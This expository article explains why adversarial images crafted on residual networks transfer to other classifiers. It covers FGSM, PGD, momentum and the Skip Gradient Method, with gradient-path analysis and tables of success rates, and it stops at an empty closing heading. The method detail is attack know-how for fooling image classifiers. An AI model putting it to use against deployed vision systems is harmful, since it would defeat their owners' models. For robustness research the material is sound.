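# Skip connections, residual gradients and the transferability of adversarial examples

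## Residual networks and transferred attacks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed by a small, bounded amount so that a model misclassifies it. Many such images also fool models that the attacker had no access to, which is called transferability. How well an image transfers depends partly on the network the attacker used to make it and partly on how the attacker computed the gradient inside that network. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a group of layers unchanged. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that images crafted on these networks transfer much better when the attacker gives more weight to the gradient that comes back through the skip connections and less to the gradient from the layers they bypass.

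### Adversarial examples and their transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a wrong label, and found changes that people could hardly see. A fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with different numbers of layers and some trained on entirely separate images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, images crafted against a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a similar network with layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of them. Images crafted against the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time. These rates are modest, but random noise of larger average size caused no errors in either network. The crafted changes must therefore point in directions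 to which both networks are sensitive.

An attacker can exploit this without seeing the target model's weights or gradients. The attacker crafts an image using gradients from a surrogate model (also called the source model), whose architecture and weights are known, then sends it to the target, a separate network. Success on the surrogate is called "white-box" and success on the target "black-box". Other black-box attacks send the target thousands of trial images and estimate its gradient from the replies. Transfer attacks need none of these queries, so they are harder to notice.

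The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attacker may change any pixel value. In most of the studies on skip connections, ε is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range, and the attacker may change every pixel by that much. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

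The standard measure of an attack is its transfer success rate, the share of images crafted on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Nearly all the experiments are untargeted, so any wrong label counts; in a targeted attack the target model must output one particular wrong label, which is much harder to achieve. Small choices in the set-up can change the rate. Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept only images that all their surrogates classified correctly. A target could still misclassify some of those images without any attack, which can inflate the rate a little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, required every network in the experiment, including the targets, to classify the clean image correctly. Wang, Ge and colleagues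 (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and concluded that the field still lacks a standard framework for evaluation. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons of raw percentages between papers.

### One-step and iterative attacks

These attacks all follow the gradient of a loss ℓ(x, y), which measures how badly the surrogate's output for image x fits the true label y. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, the attacker holds them fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

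Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. This gives the best possible step if the loss is close to linear near the image. The change in loss is then the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value. If no value can change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss, so a value with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a huge gradient. Such small changes may do so much damage because the number of terms in the sum grows with the size of the image while the cap stays fixed. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three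 colour channels has about 150,000 terms.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so a single long step often misses. Kurakin and colleagues split it into many short ones and recomputed the gradient after each, an attack known as the basic iterative method (BIM) or I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With ε at 16, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the budget. For a per-pixel limit, its "projection" onto the allowed set is the same clipping. Authors distinguish BIM from PGD in slightly different ways. In Wu and colleagues' definition, BIM divides the budget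 evenly over its T steps (α = ε/T), while PGD may take larger steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that steps of ε/T cannot take the image outside the budget, so clipping is necessary only with a random start or a larger step.

Adding steps to an attack makes it stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured both effects in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using ResNet-152, a residual network of 152 layers, as the surrogate. One-step FGSM succeeded on 72.9% of images against ResNet-152 and on 35.0% against Inception v3, a network without skip connections. The iterative version succeeded on 98.6% against ResNet-152 but only 26.7% against Inception v3. Like Xie and colleagues, they attribute the weaker transfer to overfitting, in which the iterative attack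 climbs to a peak in the surrogate's loss that may not exist in other models.

Much of the later work tries to keep the strength of iteration without this loss of transfer. Three remedies recur as baselines in the skip-connection papers:

- Momentum (MI), from the same paper by Dong and colleagues, steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the current one alone, which raised the rate from ResNet-152 to Inception v3 from 26.7% to 53.6%.
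- Input diversity (DI), from Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations, though *The Scissors Effect* (2026) treats this as a step that can hurt transfer as well as help it.
- Translation invariance (TI), which Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, smooths the gradient with a small kernel, a cheap substitute for averaging the gradients of many shifted copies of the image.

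None of these remedies depends on how the surrogate's layers are connected. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, make the same criticism of most later methods, including those that disturb the features at a chosen inner layer or retrain the surrogate. In a residual network, the connections matter a good deal because they give the gradient many routes back to the image.

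### The residual block

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, to solve a problem of training. Beyond a certain depth, extra layers made ordinary networks worse, even on the training images. On ImageNet an ordinary network of 34 layers had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one of 18 layers. Their remedy was to build the network from residual blocks, each of which outputs its input plus a learned function of that input:

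z + f(z)

The function f is the residual module, usually two or three convolutional layers, and the skip connection carries z unchanged to the addition. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push f towards zero, which is easier than teaching a stack of nonlinear layers to copy its input. With skip connections, the order reversed, and the 34-layer network had a lower error (25.03%) than the 18-layer one (27.88%).

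The addition also changes how gradients travel. The derivative of z + f(z) is 1 + f′(z), where 1 is the identity matrix and f′ is the matrix of the module's partial derivatives. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described the two terms as two routes for the gradient, one that leads straight back without passing through any weight layers and one that passes through them.

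Now put three blocks in a row, with input z₀ and output z₃:

z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀)

z₂ = z₁ + f₂(z₁)

z₃ = z₂ + f₃(z₂)

By the chain rule, the gradient at z₀ is the gradient at z₃ times one factor for each block:

∂ℓ/∂z₀ = ∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms. Each term takes either the 1 (the skip connection) or the f′ (the residual module) from every bracket. This sequence of choices is a path, and its length is the number of modules it passes through.

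| Path length | Number of paths | Terms of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | f₁′, f₂′, f₃′ |
| 2 | 3 | f₂′f₁′, f₃′f₁′, f₃′f₂′ |
| 3 | 1 | f₃′f₂′f₁′ |

The full gradient is the sum of the eight terms, each multiplied by ∂ℓ/∂z₃. The order of factors within a term matters because they are matrices. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, since a path can enter or skip each block. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) calls this the unraveled view and labels each path with a string of binary digits. For example, 101 is the path that enters the first and third blocks and skips the second, which corresponds to f₃′f₁′ in the table. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and 65,536 paths, and ResNet-152 has 50 blocks and more than 10¹⁵ paths. A plain sequential network such as VGG, a common target in these experiments, has exactly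 one path at the level of layers.

The number of paths of length k is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", so most paths are of medium length. In the 54-block network that Veit and colleagues examined, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. However, the number of paths alone is a poor measure of their influence, because the gradient along a path shrinks quickly as the path gets longer.

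The split into paths is exact for the gradient but not for the forward pass. In the forward pass, the second module receives z₀ + f₁(z₀), and because the module is nonlinear, its output does not separate into a part due to z₀ and a part due to f₁(z₀). In the backward pass, each f′ is a fixed matrix, evaluated at the input its block received on the forward pass, so the product of sums of matrices expands exactly into terms, one for each path. An attacker can therefore strengthen or weaken individual terms of the gradient without changing the surrogate's prediction for the image.

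Real ResNets differ slightly from the formula. The 2015 design applies a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, after each addition. A few blocks also change the size of the signal, and their skip connections may need a learned projection instead of a plain copy. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore called their 2016 derivation approximate for such networks. The gradient still has 2ⁿ terms, but even the term for the path that skips every block includes some ReLU masks and projection matrices. All paths also share the layers before the first block and after the last one.

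In work on skip connections, "residual gradient" means the part of the gradient that passes through residual modules. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) use it for an unrelated quantity in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, the difference between the current gradient and a reference gradient averaged over earlier steps.

### What the sign function leaves for the attacker to change

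FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant does not change the image they produce. The same is true of MI, which adds momentum, because it divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total. If an attacker rescales the paths of a residual network, only their weights relative to one another can therefore affect the image.

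Suppose that, in a two-pixel image, the short paths together contribute (2, −1) to the gradient and the long paths (−1, 3). The total is (1, 2), so the attack brightens both pixels. Scaling both contributions to a fifth gives (0.2, 0.4), which has the same signs and so produces the same attack. Scaling only the long paths to a fifth gives (1.8, −0.4), so the attack now brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The decay factor in Wu and colleagues' Skip Gradient Method makes this kind of change throughout a network. In any single step, it can reverse the attack's direction only at pixels where the paths' contributions differ in sign, because contributions with the same sign keep that sign when added with any positive weights.

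## Experiments that cut individual paths

If a residual network works as a collection of paths, removing some of them should leave the others working. Veit and colleagues tested this in 2016 by removing parts of trained networks. They wanted to explain why very deep residual networks train well, and their experiments involved no attacks. Wu and colleagues later made similar cuts in the attacker's gradient to find out which paths produce adversarial examples that transfer.

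### Deleting and reordering modules

Veit and colleagues trained their main network, which had 110 layers in 54 residual blocks, to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then deleted the residual module from one block at a time and left the skip connection in place, so that the block simply passed on its input. Almost every deletion barely changed the error, but deletions in the few blocks that reduce the signal's resolution did modest harm. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer without a size mismatch. Deleting any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance, about 10%.

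Deleting a module from a residual network destroys the half of its paths that run through that module and leaves the other half intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks the only path. The residual network's tolerance of deletions seems to come from its architecture rather than special training. Veit and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained with stochastic depth, which drops random modules during training, and it withstood deletions only slightly better than the network trained normally.

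They then deleted several modules at once, chosen at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number removed. With ten modules gone it was around 20%, against about 6% for the complete network, and with 20 gone performance fell severely. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, which is a slip). Most of the losses are long paths, because a long path is more likely to run into a deleted module. After d deletions from a network of n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survive is

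C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) stands for "n choose x". For 54 blocks the formula gives these shares:

| Path length | 1 module deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

Veit and colleagues argue that ten deletions do limited damage because many of the shorter paths, which matter most, survive. The numbers support this only loosely, since ten deletions also destroy 92% of the paths of length 11. The surviving paths may stand in for the lost ones, much as the members of an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are averaged) can replace one another. Another possibility is that each module changes the signal only a little, so the later modules still receive roughly the input they were trained on.

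Veit and colleagues also reordered the blocks, which created paths that the network never had during training. They swapped random pairs of blocks with matching sizes, putting some late transformations ahead of early ones. Again the error rose smoothly as the new order departed further from the original.

### The gradient along a single path

To measure how much gradient each path carries, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the intact network and changed only the backward pass. Deleting a module would not measure this, because it changes the forward pass. To sample a path of length k, they picked k of the 54 blocks at random. They sent the gradient only through the residual module in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. The gradient that reached the input was a single term of the expanded product, such as f₃′f₁′ in the three-block example.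 They repeated this 1,000 times for each length, recording the size of the gradient each time.

Gradient size fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path, so each of the many medium-length paths carries almost no gradient. Multiplying the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length shows that nearly all of the total gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 modules. These make up 0.45% of all paths. Each module contains two convolutional layers, so these paths pass through 10 to 34 of the network's 110 layers.

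A rough calculation gives the same range. If every module shrinks the gradient to a fraction r of its size, paths of length k contribute a total proportional to C(54, k) · rᵏ, which has the shape of a binomial distribution with mean 54r/(1 + r). When r is a quarter, the mean is about 11 modules and more than 95% of the total lies between 5 and 17.

These totals add the sizes of gradients but ignore their directions. Gradients from different paths can partly cancel, so each total is an upper limit on the combined contribution of paths of that length. Veit and colleagues therefore also tested whether a network can learn without long paths. They trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 modules active in each batch, newly chosen each time, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained in full, and the difference was not statistically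 significant.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, built a network with short paths from the start by putting several residual modules side by side in each block. Their 14-layer version had ten modules per block, and no path could pass through more than six modules. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, close to the 6.61% and 6.37% of two 110-layer residual networks with about as many parameters. Depth still mattered when networks were very shallow. An 8-layer version with four modules per block had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer residual network of equal size.

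These results concern accuracy and training rather than transferability. A path with a large gradient strongly influences how the pixels change, but the changes it produces may fool only the surrogate.

### Cutting the attacker's gradient in ResNet-18

Wu and colleagues measured transfer directly in 2020. They crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-18 with BIM, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images and a perturbation budget of 16, and tested them on VGG19. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, and at each of the last three they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module. They kept the full gradient through the first five blocks and did not change the forward pass.

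Skipping the last two residual modules raised the transfer success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%, the highest of any route tested. The route through all three modules had the lowest rate. About 480 more of the 5,000 images fooled VGG19, a far larger increase than chance would produce in a sample of this size.

The surrogate's weights, the clean images, the budget and the update rule were the same with and without the cut, so the change in the backward route must have caused the gain. Comparing a surrogate with skip connections to one without them would give weaker evidence, because the two networks would also differ in accuracy and in what they had learned.

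The weakness of long paths does not explain the gain. ResNet-18 has only eight modules, so even its longest path falls within the range of lengths that carried most of the gradient in Veit and colleagues' network. Skipping two modules removes three quarters of its 256 paths, including very short ones, such as the path that enters only the last module. The removed terms probably made up a sizeable part of the gradient, yet the attack improved without them, so they must have favoured changes to the image that worked less well on VGG19.

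Path length may not explain the result either. The last two blocks of ResNet-18 make up its final stage, which works at the lowest resolution and feeds the classifier. Skipping them shortens the paths, but it also bypasses the layers most closely tied to how the surrogate distinguishes classes. Cutting two modules near the input would help separate these explanations, but all three blocks in this experiment are near the output.

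Removing more of the residual gradient helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues, who extended the experiment to other architectures, point out that success falls if all the gradient goes through the skip connections, because it then carries very little information about the input. In ResNet-18, for example, the network averages each channel over all positions in the image just before the classifier, so the gradient that comes back from the classifier differs between channels but is identical at every position. The derivatives of the residual modules add local detail, since they depend on which features each module responded to and where. If the attacker skips every module, the gradient depends on the image only through the ReLU masks and the few layers before the first block.

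A skip connection also passes back an incomplete gradient when its block halves the width and height of the signal. It reads only one position in four, so in the backward pass the skip connection alone gives the other three no gradient. These gaps remain unless an earlier convolution spreads the gradient into them. Wu and colleagues argue that low-level information transfers better, but that an attack still needs some high-level information about the class.

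The experiment used only one target, VGG19, which has no skip connections, so the result may not hold for targets that resemble the surrogate. It also used only one attack, BIM, which is weak for transfer. Finally, cutting a path completely cannot show whether its gradient points in an unhelpful direction or is useful but has too much weight. Wu and colleagues' Skip Gradient Method addresses this last problem by shrinking the residual gradient gradually.

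### The same cuts in a vision transformer and Inception v3

Wang and colleagues kept the attack, the budget and the target and changed the surrogate. Their first alternative was ViT-B, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them in 12 blocks. Each block contains two residual modules in sequence, both with a skip connection. The first is self-attention (A), which moves information between patches, and the second is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (M), which processes each patch separately. The gradient through one block is multiplied by

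(1 + M′)(1 + A′) = 1 + A′ + M′ + M′A′

so a single transformer block has four paths, like two consecutive blocks of a ResNet.

The cuts covered the last two of ViT-B's 24 residual modules, which are an attention module and an MLP. Skipping both gave the highest transfer success, 2.32 percentage points above the ordinary attack. Skipping only the attention module helped more than skipping only the MLP. Wang and colleagues suspect that attention picks up features more specific to the surrogate, but these cuts do not test that explanation.

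The gain of 2.32 points, about 116 images in 5,000, is small next to the result on ResNet-18, but few images transfer from ViT-B to VGG19 in the first place. In the same paper's main experiments, ordinary PGD succeeded on only 14.74% of images. If BIM starts from a similar rate, skipping both modules increased its success rate by about 16% in relative terms, close to the 18% on ResNet-18.

With only two modules to cut, the experiment was unlikely to reveal the point where further cuts do harm. Such a point must exist, because an attacker who skipped every attention module would get a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel. A standard vision transformer predicts from one extra token, a vector that travels through the network alongside the patches, and only attention moves information from the patches to that token.

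*Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection* partly supports this. Its experiments scaled down the gradients of different components of vision transformers instead of cutting them, and the skip connection's gradient had the most influence on transfer. But the paper also argues that transfer improves with more gradient from the deeper blocks, those nearer the output. Its attack sends this gradient back through extra connections that exist only in the backward pass. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack transferred from ViT-B to VGG19 on 18.11% of images, compared with 14.74% for PGD.

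Both findings can hold if the gradient from a deep module reduces transferability mainly when it passes through many other modules before reaching the image. The extra connections would give it a shorter route. The cuts in ViT-B cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because they removed the deepest modules and shortened the paths at the same time.

Inception v3, the other surrogate, has no skip connections, but its blocks contain paths of different lengths. In the block that Wang and colleagues describe, the input goes through four parallel branches: one convolutional layer, a pooling step with one convolutional layer, two convolutional layers, and three convolutional layers. During backpropagation, the gradients from the four branches add up at the block's input. Wang and colleagues removed the gradient of one branch at a time and found that adversarial images transferred better the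 longer the removed branch was. Without the three-layer branch's gradient, success against VGG19 reached 35.34%, the highest rate in the test. PGD from the same surrogate reached 28.14% in their main experiments, but this is only a rough baseline because the branch-removal test used BIM.

Even the shortest branch of this Inception block contains learned weights, so the effect does not seem to require a connection that copies its input unchanged. Having both shorter and longer paths may be enough. But the branches also differ in the size and number of their filters, so removing the longest one also changes the mix of filters.

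## Reducing the residual gradient in ResNets and DenseNets

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) of Wu and colleagues weakens the residual gradient without removing it. Each time the gradient passes back through a residual module, the attacker multiplies it by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. The gradient through the skip connections is unchanged, and the same γ applies to every block.

### From one decay factor to a weight for each path

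SGM leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, the decay changes each block's factor from 1 + f′ to 1 + γf′. For a network of L blocks, the attacker computes

g = ∂ℓ/∂z_L · (1 + γf_L′) ⋯ (1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′) · ∂z₀/∂x

where the last factor covers the layers before the first block. FGSM, PGD or any other gradient attack then uses g in place of the true gradient. The extra work is one multiplication per module, a negligible cost.

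For three blocks, the product of the brackets is

1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + γ²(f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + γ³f₃′f₂′f₁′

so a path through k modules has a weight of γᵏ. As an illustration, suppose that every f′ is simply the number 0.5. A path of length 1 then contributes 0.5 to the ordinary gradient, a path of length 2 contributes 0.25, and so on. With γ at 0.5, each module contributes a factor of 0.25 instead.

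| Path length | Number of paths | Total, γ = 1 | Share, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 0.5 | Share, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 51% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 44% | 0.75 | 38% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 22% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 4% | 0.016 | 1% |

In a deep network, the same γ shifts the balance much further toward short paths. The 54-block network of Veit and colleagues behaved roughly as if each block shrank the gradient to a quarter of its size, which makes the average path length, weighted by gradient size, about 11 blocks. A γ of 0.5 reduces the quarter to an eighth and the average to 6 blocks. A γ of 0.2 reduces the average to about 2.6.

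In the expansion above, a path's weight depends only on the number of modules on it, so f₁′ and f₃′ each have a weight of γ. Wu and colleagues describe the effect slightly differently, writing that the decay accumulates during backpropagation and so shrinks residual gradients more times in lower layers (those nearer the image) than in higher layers. This is true of the gradient when it arrives at a module, because a gradient that reaches the first module has already crossed all the blocks above it. But a gradient that leaves the last module still has to cross all the blocks below, so both have crossed every block once by the time they reach the pixels. In their later paper, Wang and colleagues state the rule in terms of the number of modules on a path.

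Reducing the residual gradient is equivalent to strengthening the skip gradient, because 1 + γf′ equals γ(1/γ + f′) and the sign function ignores the overall scale of g. For example, halving the residual gradient in every block produces the same attack as doubling the skip gradient in every block.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) likens the decay to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but applied only to the gradient. If the attacker independently kept each module's gradient with probability γ and deleted it otherwise, the result would on average equal the decayed gradient g exactly.

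For any γ below 1, g is not the gradient of the surrogate's loss, so a very small step along it usually raises that loss less than an ordinary step of the same size. This hardly weakened the iterative attack on the surrogate itself. After ten steps, SGM fooled ResNet-152 on 99.87% of images, compared with 99.91% for PGD.

### Implementation in ResNets and DenseNets

Wu and colleagues published code that applies the decay through backward hooks, functions that edit the gradient as it passes through a layer. They attach the hooks to ReLUs because the skip connections contain none. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use bottleneck modules of three convolutional layers with two ReLUs between them. Multiplying by γ at both ReLUs would scale the module's gradient by γ², so each hook must multiply by √γ instead. The ReLU that follows the addition lies on every path, so scaling the gradient there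 would not affect the attack.

In the few ResNet blocks that change the size of the signal, the skip connection contains a convolution. The code doesn't scale the gradient through that convolution, so the decay depends on the gradient's route, not on whether it passes through learned weights. The example commands in the code's documentation swap the names of the two main surrogates. The command under the ResNet-152 heading runs DenseNet-201 with the γ meant for ResNet-152, and the command under the DenseNet-201 heading runs ResNet-152 with the γ meant for DenseNet-201.

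DenseNets need a separate explanation because they stack feature maps instead of adding them. In *Densely connected convolutional networks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017) connected each layer to all later layers, so a network of L layers has L(L + 1)/2 direct connections instead of L. Each layer takes the outputs of all earlier layers, stacked as channels, and appends its own output to the stack. Stacking requires feature maps of the same size. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) explains that the network is therefore divided into dense blocks, with the layers that shrink the maps between them.

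Let s be the stack before a module and H the module's function. After the module the stack is [s, H(s)], in which s survives as an exact copy. On the backward pass, the gradient for s has two parts:

gradient at the copied channels + (gradient at the new channels) · H′

The first part acts as the skip connection and the second as the residual module. SGM multiplies the second part by γ, and the code does this in every dense block. A path through k modules again has a weight of γᵏ.

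The two designs still respond differently to strong decay. In a ResNet, the skip connection carries gradient back from every channel of a block's output. In a dense block, the gradient at the channels a module adds can flow back only through that module, so SGM always reduces it at least once. DenseNet-201's largest dense block starts with 256 channels and adds 1,536, so a small γ suppresses the gradient from most of its output. This may be one reason DenseNets work best with milder decay than ResNets.

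### Eight surrogates against Inception v3

Wu and colleagues first compared PGD with and without SGM on five ResNets and three DenseNets, testing the images on Inception v3. They used the same number of images and the same budget as for the path cuts, took ten steps of size 2 with a γ of 0.5 for every surrogate, and repeated each attack five times. The table adds the number of residual modules in each surrogate. The ResNet counts come from the architecture table of He and colleagues. The DenseNet counts are the number of layers in the model's name, minus the five outside the dense blocks, divided by two because each module has two layers.

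| Surrogate | Residual modules | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.6 |
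| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.5 |

The standard deviation over the five runs was below one point in every case, so even the small gain on ResNet-18 is much larger than the variation between runs. As in the path cuts, only the backward pass differs between the two columns, so SGM must have caused the gains. These results extend the evidence from the cuts to much deeper surrogates and a different target.

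ResNet-18 is the exception. Removing the gradient of its last two modules had raised transfer to VGG19 by almost ten points, while SGM raised it to Inception v3 by only 5.7 points. The two experiments differ in target, attack and the modules they affect, so they do not show which form of reduction works better for ResNet-18.

### Choosing the decay factor

Wu and colleagues then varied γ from 0.1 to 1 and tested the images on VGG19, Inception v3 and SE154, a 154-layer network that learns how strongly to weight each of its channels. With DenseNet surrogates, transfer improved as γ fell to about 0.5 and declined below that, whereas with ResNet surrogates it kept improving down to 0.2. When ResNet-152 was the surrogate, the success rate against Inception v3 rose from 44.84% at a γ of 0.5 to 57.22% at 0.2.

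The path cuts left open whether the residual gradient is purely harmful. If it were, transfer should improve all the way to the smallest γ, but these curves peak earlier. This suggests that the residual gradient is useful but has too much weight in an ordinary attack. Using one γ for the whole network shows only the average effect, however, and the best weight could vary from full to none across modules.

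An attacker cannot tune γ on the target without querying it. Wu and colleagues found that tuning on the target is unnecessary, because the best γ depends on the surrogate and hardly changes between targets. The attacker can craft images on the surrogate with several values of γ, test them on any other available model, and keep the value that works best. For example, an attacker who tests DenseNet-201's images on VGG19 would choose γ = 0.5, which is also the best value against SE154.

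Wang and colleagues repeated the sweep with six surrogates and reached the same conclusion. ResNet-50 did best with γ at about 0.2 against both ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. Inception v3 has no residual modules, so they shrank the gradient once for every learned layer on a branch. It did best with γ at about 0.6, and they suggest that stronger decay can make the gradient vanish in a network without skip connections. As a compromise, they used 0.6 with every surrogate in their main experiments. Their results for ResNets therefore probably understate how well SGM works with a γ chosen for the surrogate.

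### Comparison with other transfer attacks

For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. They compared SGM with momentum (MI), input diversity (DI) and translation invariance (TI), each over ten steps. These are the transfer success rates from the best ResNet surrogate and the best DenseNet surrogate to three of the targets:

| Surrogate | Attack | VGG19 | SE154 | Inception v3 |
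|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | PGD | 45.03% | 29.35% | 26.56% |
| ResNet-152 | TI | 54.59% | 41.89% | 37.97% |
| ResNet-152 | MI | 65.42% | 53.07% | 50.22% |
| ResNet-152 | DI | 74.01% | 57.49% | 53.95% |
| ResNet-152 | SGM | 79.90% | 61.83% | 57.22% |
| DenseNet-201 | PGD | 57.61% | 39.78% | 36.01% |
| DenseNet-201 | TI | 54.90% | 40.40% | 39.13% |
| DenseNet-201 | MI | 75.09% | 64.38% | 59.62% |
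| DenseNet-201 | DI | 78.11% | 61.75% | 60.04% |
| DenseNet-201 | SGM | 82.66% | 72.03% | 65.48% |

SGM had the highest success rate against every target other than the surrogate itself. Its lead over the next best attack ranged from 1.4 percentage points (ResNet-152 surrogate, Inception v4 target) to 8.5 points (DenseNet-201 surrogate, ResNet-152 target). When Wu and colleagues reran their released code against VGG19, the results for PGD, MI and SGM were within 1.3 points of those in the paper.

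SGM's lead with ResNet-152 as the source model depends on tuning γ. With γ set to 0.5, as in the first experiment, its 44.84% success rate against Inception v3 would have been well below those of both MI and DI. Wu and colleagues tuned γ but ran the rival attacks with the settings from their original papers, which gives SGM some advantage. Still, the rates for MI and DI were almost the same as those Xie and colleagues had reported for attacks from a similar 152-layer ResNet on Inception v3, which were 50.1% for MI and 53.8% for DI.

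Larger changes to the image cannot alone explain why SGM transfers better, although attacks with the same budget can differ in how much of it they use. Measured by the root mean square over all pixels, on the scale of 0 to 255, PGD changed the images by 6.29, SGM by 7.71 and MI by 12.55, yet SGM transferred better than MI. Ten steps of 2 in random directions would produce a change of about 6.3 by the same measure. PGD's value is close to this, so its steps may often undo one another. The higher value for SGM suggests that its gradients are somewhat more consistent from one step to the next.

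SGM combines easily with MI and DI because it changes only the backward pass, which they leave alone. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, adding SGM to either MI or DI raised the success rate by 12 to 22 points. Adding it to both at once gave smaller gains because fewer images were left to win:

| Target | MI + DI | MI + DI + SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 87.16% | 93.00% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.28% | 93.92% |
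| SE154 | 79.80% | 89.86% |
| Inception v3 | 76.68% | 85.72% |
| Inception v4 | 75.20% | 81.23% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 71.05% | 80.50% |

SGM reduced the number of images that failed to transfer by a quarter to a half. If it only repeated what momentum and input diversity already do, adding it to both should have made little difference.

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) independently tested SGM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five other networks as targets. It added SGM to a 300-step iterative FGSM attack and reported results for the best of nine values of γ. At a perturbation budget of about 13 out of 255, SGM raised the average success rate from 38.64% to 52.12%. The rate rose against all five targets, by between 7 and 19 points, so the effect does not depend on Wu and colleagues' ten-step attack or their choice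 of targets.

However, three other methods did better in the same test. TAP and ILA, which increase the disturbance at inner layers of the surrogate, averaged 64.12% and 67.76%. Guo and colleagues' own method, LinBP, averaged 75.53%. It computes the backward pass as if some ReLUs were absent, so gradient also flows back through units those ReLUs had switched off.

Removing ReLUs from the backward pass strengthens the gradient through the residual modules, whereas SGM weakens it. Guo and colleagues noticed this conflict and scaled each affected module's gradient back to its ordinary size. Adding SGM's decay, with a factor of 0.5, then raised the average further, to 78.88%. Both the direction of the gradient inside the modules and the weight of the modules therefore seem to matter, though SGM added only about three points at this stage.

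### One-step attacks and adversarially trained targets

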